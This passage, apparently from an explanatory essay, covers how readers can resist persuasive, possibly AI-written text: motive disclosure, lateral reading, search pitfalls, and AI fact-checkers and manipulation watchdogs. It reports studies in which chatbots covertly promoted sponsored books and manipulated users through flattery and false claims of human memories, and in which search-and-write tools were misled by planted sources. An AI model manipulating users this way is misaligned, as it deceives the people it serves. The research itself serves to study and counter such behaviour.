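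Knowing what a seller wants protects buyers only if it changes what they think of the product, and perhaps these participants didn't much care whether a book was sponsored. Unlike a person arguing about immigration, someone looking for a novel may have no view to defend and be glad of a recommendation, and a sponsored book can be as enjoyable as any other. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and again offered $1 in place of the book, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

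The bottom row matters more to someone reading a calm, unsigned text. When the chatbot hid its aim, people almost never identified the promoted books, so a reader can't count on sensing a motive. But hiding the aim also made the chatbot less persuasive, perhaps because a persuader has to push less hard to stay hidden. The discreet chatbot had about half the effect of the open one (21 percentage points instead of 41), measured from the 20% that chance would produce. This fits with Velez and colleagues' finding that covert arguments barely moved opinion over eight weeks.

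### The cost to honest writers

Honest writers have aims too. A doctor who explains a vaccine trial wants patients to get the vaccine, and warning patients about persuasion can make them discount true information as well as false.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked their chatbot's claims with the same kind of automated fact-check that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and it rated about 96% of them as accurate. Their disclosure therefore halved the effect of mostly true statements. That isn't necessarily a loss, because true statements can be selective and this chatbot was instructed to argue for one side. The experiment can't show whether people ended up with better-informed opinions or just opinions closer to their original ones.

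*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides a clearer case of harm. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party.

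Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had held the belief firmly, the warning lowered the share who fully reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Trust in AI also fell. The warned participants wrote and argued more, much like the people in the British experiment who knew the chatbot's aim, but the evidence they resisted here was mostly good.

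Democrats and Republicans had read opposite accusations about the same chatbot. Anyone who wants to protect a false belief can similarly tell people that whoever contradicts it has an agenda. Readers should be as careful with claims about a writer's motives as with the writer's own claims.

Attaching a warning to everything would also make honest chatbots less persuasive. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine chatbots in ten are honest and move people 10 points closer to the truth, while the tenth moves them 10 points away. Over one conversation with each, a warning that halves every shift would prevent 5 points of harm and lose 45 points of benefit.

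People might become more discerning if they asked what each writer wants and grew warier only when the answer gave them a reason, but none of these experiments tested this. The researchers either told participants the writer's aim or made them suspicious, so participants never had to work out for themselves who was trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that repeated warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them.

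Most of the successful warnings came before political conversations, so they may not work as well for articles. Spearing and colleagues' warnings about AI, for instance, had no clear effect on how much people relied on a misleading article.

### Who wants the branches closed?

Two invented notes show what different kinds of disclosure would add to the library passage:

> **Invented text**
>
> An AI helped to write this article.

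> **Invented text**
>
> The council ordered this article to win support for closing branches. It asked the writer not to mention opening hours.

The note about AI gives readers no reason to change their minds about the branches, but the note about the council reveals the fact that undermines the argument, so a manipulator would leave it out.

Without such a note, a reader can still work out part of what the writer wants. The writer ends the passage by calling closure "the responsible choice", so they want people to accept closing some branches. But the passage doesn't identify the writer. Several people could plausibly have written it, and each would have a different reason to leave something out.

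| Possible writer | What they might want | What they might not mention |
|---|---|---|
| A council officer | A balanced budget | The council's own cuts to opening hours |
| A property developer | The site of a branch | What the land is worth |
| A library manager | More staff in fewer branches | Which neighbourhoods would lose out |

Imagining the council officer is the quickest way so far to notice that the opening hours are missing. Readers don't need to know statistics; they only need to remember that people rarely draw attention to their own part in a problem.

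None of these motives makes the passage wrong. The council may be short of money, and a librarian defending the branches would also have a motive, because their job is at stake. Readers may ask about motives only when a text annoys them, but a resident who already wants the branches closed should also ask who wrote the passage.

The version narrated by a parent from Mill Lane is harder to judge. A parent who has used the branch for years and still wants closures seems to be arguing against their own interest, so readers may stop looking for a motive. If the council invented the parent, the aim is the same as in the original but harder to see, and readers can't tell from either version who paid for it.

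## Leaving the page to check the source and the claims

A reader usually has to look outside a text to find out who paid for it. Lateral reading means leaving a page to check its author and claims against other sources. The name comes from the row of browser tabs that professional fact-checkers open beside the original page.

Lessons in lateral reading tend to improve people's judgement, and the method doesn't depend on how a text sounds. But a careless search can make a false story more convincing, and nobody has time to look up every claim a language model can produce.

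### The steps

Mike Caulfield turned the habit into four steps called SIFT, which many librarians now teach:

1. **Stop.** Don't react to the text or share it yet.
2. **Investigate the source.** Search for the author or organisation and read what others say about them.
3. **Find better coverage.** See whether reliable outlets report the same thing.
4. **Trace the claim to its origin.** Follow a statistic, quotation or picture back to where it first appeared.

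Facciani and Malow, in *How to Avoid Falling for Fake Videos*, recommend SIFT for AI-made videos too. They point out that viewers only have to check whether other evidence agrees with the video, not outsmart the AI.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

The method comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study in which 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates thought aloud while judging live websites.

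In one task, historians, students and fact-checkers compared articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article was calm and had a summary, references and a doctor's name. Seven of the ten historians mentioned its references, mostly as a reason to trust it. Sixty percent of the students thought the College was the more reliable source, while every fact-checker chose the Academy.

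One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the College by name. When he returned to the page, he noticed the advice that "no group should be singled out" in anti-bullying programmes, and recognised it as a way of leaving out gay students. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

The second task was to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, a site arguing against higher minimum wages. It belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which described its research as nonpartisan. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

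| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time needed by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Nine students never left the College's first page, so the time in the table covers only the other 16.

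Digital Promise notes that the fact-checkers also spent longer than the others looking through search results. Teachers call this click restraint, which means reading the list of results for signs of who is behind each one before choosing which to open.

This was a small study, and the fact-checkers were professionals. The researchers also chose organisations that journalists had already investigated. A fact-checker could find the truth about minimumwage.com in two minutes because a *New York Times* reporter had visited the institute's supposed office. A site set up last week may have no such coverage.

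### What lessons achieve

Wineburg's group turned the fact-checkers' habits into a school curriculum and tested it in Lincoln, Nebraska. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 students who took six lessons over three months with 228 who had their usual classes. The students who took the six lessons improved more. Their scores doubled, according to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), but they still earned only half of the available points.

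A later paper puts the Lincoln effect at 0.34 standard deviations. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of lessons on judging sources and found a larger average effect, 0.55 standard deviations, in the 14 on lateral reading. That was the largest average among the four approaches compared. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a modest loss (−0.34) to a very large gain (1.44).

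The effect also depends on what researchers measure. Across all four approaches, lessons changed how people searched by 0.51 standard deviations but improved their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. People seem to learn how to search more easily than how to draw the right conclusion from what they find.

This is a reason to be cautious about programmes that mainly report changes in behaviour. CIVIX's *The Evidence* reports that lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% among 2,324 Canadian school students who took its course. CIVIX runs the course, and its summary mentions no comparison group. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* reports that scores rose by 18% among 3,488 Georgia State University students who took 150 minutes of online lessons. People involved in the lessons made that comparison, which was also before-and-after.

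Students may also believe they already do this. Before the lessons in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, students in an American civics course said they used such strategies between "sometimes" and "often". The Canadian students, whose answers researchers examined directly, did so 11% of the time. The Canadian students were younger than the Americans, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports suspect.

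Very short lessons have done less well. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues studied 2,288 students in northern Italy. Some watched a 21-minute video demonstrating lateral reading, then judged Instagram posts about science on their phones. On average, they did no better than students who hadn't seen it. The few who said they had read laterally were more accurate, but they may have been keener students to begin with.

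The Italian students who had seen no video were already suspicious enough. They rejected 77% of the unscientific posts but accepted only 32% of the sound ones. Another video in the trial, on manipulation techniques, made students more sceptical of both kinds of post.

It is unclear how long the benefits last. CIVIX found no decline in lateral reading six weeks after its course. A trial with 2,666 German adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, compared a lesson on looking up a news outlet with one on searching for a claim. Both lessons produced small improvements in discernment, some of which could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the taught groups were no longer clearly ahead, but they hadn't necessarily forgotten anything, because discernment had improved in every group, including among people who had taken neither lesson.

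On average, the lesson on looking up the outlet lowered trust in unreliable sources, while the lesson on searching for the claim raised trust in reliable ones. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* found both benefits when people learned to consult outside sources.

The Lincoln and Canadian studies predate ChatGPT. The Digital Inquiry Group now offers a lesson called *AI Chatbot Claims*, in which students use lateral reading to investigate what a chatbot tells them. There doesn't seem to be a trial yet showing that such lessons protect people from AI-written persuasion.

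### Why fluent wording shouldn't matter

There is still good reason to expect lateral reading to work on AI-written text, because a language model can change a text's wording but not what a newspaper reported about the author five years ago. The fact-checkers would have found the same information about the College of Pediatricians whether its article was clumsy or elegant, because they hardly read it before leaving the page.

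Lateral reading also depends less on the reader's own knowledge. Reliance on that knowledge is probably the weak point of Spearing and colleagues' warning about AI. According to an essay in Education Week (2023), it is "sheer hubris" to think that school biology equips anyone to evaluate research on viruses. But readers don't need to know any economics or biology to find out whether a professor exists or who funds an institute.

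However, writers control some of what a search finds. They choose their organisation's name, write its "About" page and can buy a dot-org address, as anyone can. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study left minimumwage.com to look it up, but typed little more than the site's name. She got a whole page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate, gave up and went back to reading the article.

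### Searches that raised belief in false stories

That historian learned nothing, but searching online can also leave people worse off by making misinformation seem more true. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

The researchers took popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants judged the same articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. In the second, third and fourth experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated a story as true.

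| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| First: new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| Second: people reconsidered their first answer | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| Third: the second experiment's articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Fourth: COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| Fifth: recorded Google searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false stories in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false story changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to "false".

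But belief in true stories tended to rise as well, so searching made people more trusting rather than more suspicious in general. Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough idea of discernment, which improved by 1.5 and 4.3 points in the first and fifth experiments and worsened by 5.0, 1.9 and 3.7 points in the other three. Together, the experiments show no consistent effect on how well people told true stories from false ones, which is a poor result for advice meant to help them do so.

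The most likely explanation is what researchers call a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material. Reputable outlets may ignore a false story, and fact-checkers may take weeks to reach it or never check it. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from one another, so a search returns several pages that seem to confirm it.

The recorded searches fit this explanation. Among people looking up a false story, 38% got at least one unreliable news site in their top ten results, compared with 15% of those looking up a true one. Searching raised belief in false stories among people whose results were at least 10% unreliable, and made no difference among those who got only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

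The search results depended heavily on what people typed. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase that hardly anyone uses except people who believe the story. Searches with "famine" but not "engineered" before it returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of searches with the full phrase returned at least one.

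Avoiding pasted headlines would solve only part of the problem, because most of the searches that returned unreliable sites were in people's own words. Out of every 100 searches for a false story, about 9 would use a pasted headline, and roughly 7 of those would return an unreliable site. So would roughly 19 of the other 91.

Other research is more encouraging. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But these viewers were doubtful to begin with, and plenty of good information on the subject may have been available by then. The German trial found no sign that teaching people to search for claims backfired. Aslett and colleagues only encouraged people to search and gave them brief instructions, so their results are a warning about searching without much training, not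 a test of lateral reading as teachers now teach it.

### When AI writes the search results

Language models make it easier to fill a data void. The propaganda site DCWeekly doubled its output after it began using AI, and someone could use the same tools to write for a dozen sites that appear to confirm one another.

Agreement between sites is good evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each news outlet is three times as likely to carry a true story as a false one. One report then triples the odds that the story is true, and two independent reports multiply them by nine. If the second outlet copied the first, its report adds nothing, and neither would ten more copies. A reader who counts matching reports without checking where each outlet got its information could become almost certain of a story that has a single source.

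People have trouble recognising machine-written evidence. In *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025), 20 people judged ten pieces of misinformation before and after reading evidence that included AI-made fakes. They identified 74% of the fake visual evidence as AI-generated, but only 30% of the fake text. After reading the evidence, they reversed 42% of the verdicts they had first got right.

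Participants in that test were given the fakes, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary search would return them. The test also had very few participants. But it suggests what could happen to a conscientious reader who leaves a misleading page and lands on others that AI wrote to support it.

AI tools that search the web and write up their findings have the same weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading material leads such tools to false conclusions. An AI summary at the top of search results may therefore repeat a falsehood from the sites below it, so it doesn't count as a separate source. It is still unclear how often this happens in everyday searches.

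The same paper includes instructions for an AI judging whether a document's main claim is real, and they would suit human readers too. The AI must search for specific numbers, dates and named studies, look up the institution, and distrust web addresses that merely look plausible. To guard against general suspicion, it must not call a claim false just because the claim is unfamiliar.

### An hour of checking for nine minutes of chat

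Lateral reading is quick when a reader only needs to look up one source. The fact-checkers took less than three and a half minutes to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. Checking everything a persuasive chatbot asserts takes longer, since a nine-minute chat can contain more than 25 factual claims.

The chatbot can produce 25 claims every nine minutes. Checking them at three minutes each would take 75 minutes, and most people would likely need longer. The students who succeeded in tracing minimumwage.com took almost seven minutes, and at that rate 25 claims would take nearly three hours.

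People are unlikely to spend nearly this long. Wineburg and McGrew cite Microsoft research in which users spent at most 70 seconds on 80% of the pages they visited. In *Fact checkers outperform historians when evaluating online information* (2017), Wineburg says that ten minutes of research would be "an act of incredible civic duty" and asks how best to use them.

*Moving Beyond Willpower* accepts that lateral reading and SIFT can work, but objects that they depend on people having the willpower to use them in the moment, despite habit and whatever an algorithm shows them next. It suggests that librarians help students change what reaches them in the first place. Someone who follows a few reliable news outlets will have fewer pages to check.

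### Choosing which claims to check

In ten minutes, a reader can check one source and perhaps two claims. Picking the claims at random would be a poor use of that time. If errors are spread evenly, checking two random claims would catch at least one error 29% of the time at the average error rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' study (16%), and 51% of the time at the 30% rate of the most persuasive combinations. For the chatbot that Costello and colleagues told to argue for conspiracy theories truthfully, the chance would be about 11%.

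Even a successful catch may not matter, since the error could be in a detail that has no bearing on the conclusion. A better way is to look for the claims that hold the argument up:

1. Put the conclusion into one sentence.
2. Go through the claims and ask of each, "If this were false, would the conclusion still follow?" Ignore those for which the answer is yes.
3. Look for a step that the writer takes for granted between the remaining claims and the conclusion.
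4. Check that step first, then the most surprising of the remaining claims.

This procedure is based on the arithmetic, not on a trial, so we don't know how well ordinary readers could carry it out. The third step is the hardest because the text's assumptions are unstated. It is also the step that deals with selective evidence, since confirming 25 true claims one by one would only make a reader trust a selective writer more.

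### Finding the missing library figures

The library passage has no author to look up, so the reader has to start with its claims. Its conclusion is that closing some branches is responsible. The visitor figures support that conclusion only if falling visits mean that residents want the libraries less. The passage gives no argument for this assumption, which is the first thing to check.

What the reader types next will decide whether the search succeeds. In the fictional town, the results might look like this:

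| Search | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A sentence pasted from the passage | Copies of the passage |
| "Library visits fell 31%" | Articles that repeat the figure |
| The town's name and "library visits by year" | The low point in 2021 and the recovery since |
| The town's name and "library opening hours cut" | Reports of the shorter hours |

The first two searches would make the passage look well supported. The third applies the last step of SIFT. The figure of 138,000 presumably comes from the council's yearly statistics, and the same table would probably list the years in between. Tracing a number to its origin is more useful than confirming it, because the original often includes what the writer chose not to quote.

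The opening hours would probably be in a different document, so even a reader who found the visitor table could miss them. The fourth search helps only a reader who already suspects that the hours have changed. Its wording is a little loaded because "cut" assumes the answer, so "library opening hours 2019" would be fairer. If the old timetable isn't online, the reader can phone the branch and ask what its old hours were.

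## Asking another AI to check

Phoning the branch takes a few minutes, but checking every claim from one persuasive chat could take hours. A chatbot with web access can run the searches far faster, and many people already use one to check claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

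A second AI can judge whether a text is true, argue the other side, list what the text leaves out, or watch a conversation and warn of manipulation. Researchers have studied the first use most. Recent AI checkers usually judge well-covered news stories correctly and make people's beliefs more accurate, but people also believe them when they are wrong.

### Why the early results were bad

The best-known early experiment found no benefit from AI fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw ones by people, and others saw none. Human fact-checks widened the gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's narrowed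 it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but recognised only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. People's belief in the 4 mislabelled headlines fell by almost 13 points, while their belief in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts every "unsure" as a mistake and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, which is close to chance.

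Newer checkers do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans used GPT-5.1 with web search as a fact checker. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned the checker about each one, then rated the headline again. The checker labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and the version of the checker.

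| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

These figures help explain the earlier failure. Suppose a checker is right nine times in ten and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. Based on the first experiment's figures, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.74 points (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96) and trust in false ones would fall by 0.66, widening the gap between them by 1.4 points. If the checker were right half the time and people reacted to it the same way, the gap would widen by only 0.15.

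He and colleagues made the task fairly easy for the checker. They took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the checker to cite such sites where possible, so the answer was often already online. A story that nobody has investigated yet is harder to check.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested something closer to that situation. It asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It found multiple errors, including one model's description of a fake council poster as official, and warned against relying on chatbots during breaking news.

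How well an AI checks for manipulation also depends on the product. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well, but that the AI summaries above search results left false narratives unchallenged more often than the search engines themselves did. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's mostly did not.

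### The checker is persuasive too

A reader who can't judge a fluent text and asks an AI to check it must then judge the AI's answer, which is also fluent. In He and colleagues' experiments, a wrong verdict from the AI lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts had this effect even though nearly all of the AI's first answers cited sources.

The checker may also have been set up to favour one side. A study by He and colleagues tested a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each of which searched only news sites with that leaning. Most participants noticed the slant, but both versions still changed how much they trusted the headlines. The slant made a small difference, and only for some true headlines. People therefore accept corrections from a checker they disagree with, which helps when the checker is right but also means that whoever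 configures a popular one could mislead people across the political spectrum.

### Help that leaves no skill behind

Even an accurate AI checker may not help people once they have to judge without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They discussed the items with GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and then they judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

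Talking to the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes.

This may not be a lasting loss of skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. People may have been tired after the conversations, or have stopped making an effort once the AI had been doing the work. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't show that the AI caused the decline. People's own judgement did not measurably improve over a month of accurate help.

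The 21-point gain also overstates how much the checker helps, because the researchers removed the six items their system had misjudged before the study began. Participants were therefore using a checker that had got every remaining item right, which gave them little reason to practise doubting it. One participant wrote in the last session, "I was fairly passive in this process".

How the AI helped may matter. People were better at judging fakes on their own after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). When it played devil's advocate, they did much worse during the conversation (−0.56). But the AI played devil's advocate in only an eighth of the cases, and Rani and colleagues tested so many strategies that some of these links could be due to chance.

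How people use a chatbot's answers also seems to matter. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on 77 people who did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. The people it misled least tended to check its answer and then work more independently, while those it misled most kept going back to what it had written. Careful people may simply work that way, so copying the habit might not give others the same protection.

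### Election rumours and supplied facts

AI can also prepare people for a falsehood, using the inoculation method. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Some read an AI-written article rebutting a rumour, such as one about hacked voting machines, while the others read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. The researchers adapted these rumour articles from real ones on the right-wing site Breitbart, according to *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), an announcement of the published study.

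On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who read about remote work and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who read the rebuttal. The difference was smaller a week later but still detectable. The rebuttal also raised confidence in facts about elections, so it didn't just make people doubt everything.

A companion study of 5,432 voters, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), delivered similar material through either a chatbot or an article. Taken together, the two formats lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 in a follow-up after the election. The chatbot did no better than the article at reducing belief, but only about a tenth of participants received the article, so the study could have missed a small difference.

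These voters got help before they met the rumour, whereas a reader who consults a checker has usually read the text already. Later corrections can also work, since Costello and colleagues' second chatbot reversed the conspiracy beliefs that the first had induced. But in the election studies, the researchers gave the AI official information on election security. A reader can do something similar by giving a checker the original report or statistics along with the text. The checker should then have to guess less, although the studies didn't compare AIs with and without the official information.

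### Warnings during a conversation

A separate program can also watch a chatbot while someone uses it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested one with 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. At ten points, the researchers had the chatbot try to steer the participants, for instance by flattering them, claiming human memories or praising one hotel much more warmly than another. When the program detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and a message named the suspected trick.

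People who got no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while people who could dismiss each warning and carry on followed 53.7%. Half of the first group chose an expensive hotel with poorer reviews, compared with 13% of the second. Making people write a reply to each warning seemed to work less well. They followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which wasn't clearly different from the result for either of the first two groups. People briefed on the tricks beforehand followed about 60%, a drop that fell just short of a clear effect.

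The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings didn't increase flagging or people's general awareness of being manipulated.

The program also made mistakes. In the group with dismissable warnings, it caught about 8.7 of the ten planned manipulations and gave about 4.1 warnings at other points, so roughly a third of its warnings were probably false alarms. The published compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't show whether the warnings also put people off good ones. If they did, some of the benefit came from general suspicion.

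The tricks in this test were fairly blatant, and none involved selective evidence. Software misses much of the persuasion that models have rewritten to be subtle, so an AI checker finding nothing wrong wouldn't be good evidence that a calm chatbot is being fair.

### Opening sources and asking a second company

Asking an AI for sources helps only people who read them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which checking an AI's sources made people better at judging when to rely on it, though they still trusted it too much. Other studies found that people often don't open the links. A chatbot can also misdescribe a real page or cite one that doesn't exist, and the quickest way to catch either error is to open the link and look for the claim.

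Asking the chatbot how confident it is gives weaker protection. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked its answer. In their experiment with 5,151 Americans, labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, which someone checking an article may never find out.

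Another option is to ask a chatbot from a different company. Comparing chatbots was among the least common checks in Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users. Agreement between two chatbots adds little evidence if they share the same errors, as with news sites that copy one another.

Suppose two chatbots each judge 80% of claims correctly and always answer "true" or "false". If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that AI advisers that make similar errors can be unanimous and wrong. Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text and may find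 the same web pages, so they probably share some errors.

Chatbots don't all make the same mistakes. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. A contradiction like that at least gives the reader a reason to look further. The study compared the chatbots' verdicts and didn't test whether people who consult both judge claims better.

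Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check, because it can repeat a mistake as easily as a correct answer. In a small experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated its answer.

### Two requests about the library passage

"Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator. A good checker asked this about the library passage would confirm its three figures and might add some context, though the user hasn't asked for any. In experiments by He and colleagues, a "true" verdict raised trust in true headlines by about one point out of five. An accurate verdict on the library passage could likewise make it more convincing, even though the passage is misleading.

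"What is missing?" might produce an answer like this:

> **Invented text**
>
> The passage omits visit numbers for the years between 2019 and 2025, the libraries' opening hours, the number of e-book loans, the savings from closing branches, and how far residents would have to travel.

This answer points to the opening hours, which a reader searching alone could easily miss. The AI can suggest them without knowing anything about the town, because shorter hours are an obvious reason for fewer visits to any library.

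The second request also requires less trust in the checker, because following up a useless suggestion only wastes time, while accepting a wrong verdict leaves the reader with a false belief. The AI could still omit the most important item or list gaps that don't affect the conclusion. The experiments above didn't test this request, and the closest evidence, Rani and colleagues' result for guiding questions, is weak.

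Asking the AI for the other side's best case would be riskier, because it might quote only the 72.5% rise since 2021 and leave the reader with two selective texts.

A longer request would deal with some of these problems:

> **Invented text**
>
> Which missing facts could change this conclusion, and where could I look up each one? Don't tell me whether you agree with it.

If the answer suggests comparing the libraries' timetables for 2019 and 2025, the reader should look for the timetables rather than ask the AI what the hours were, because it might make them up.
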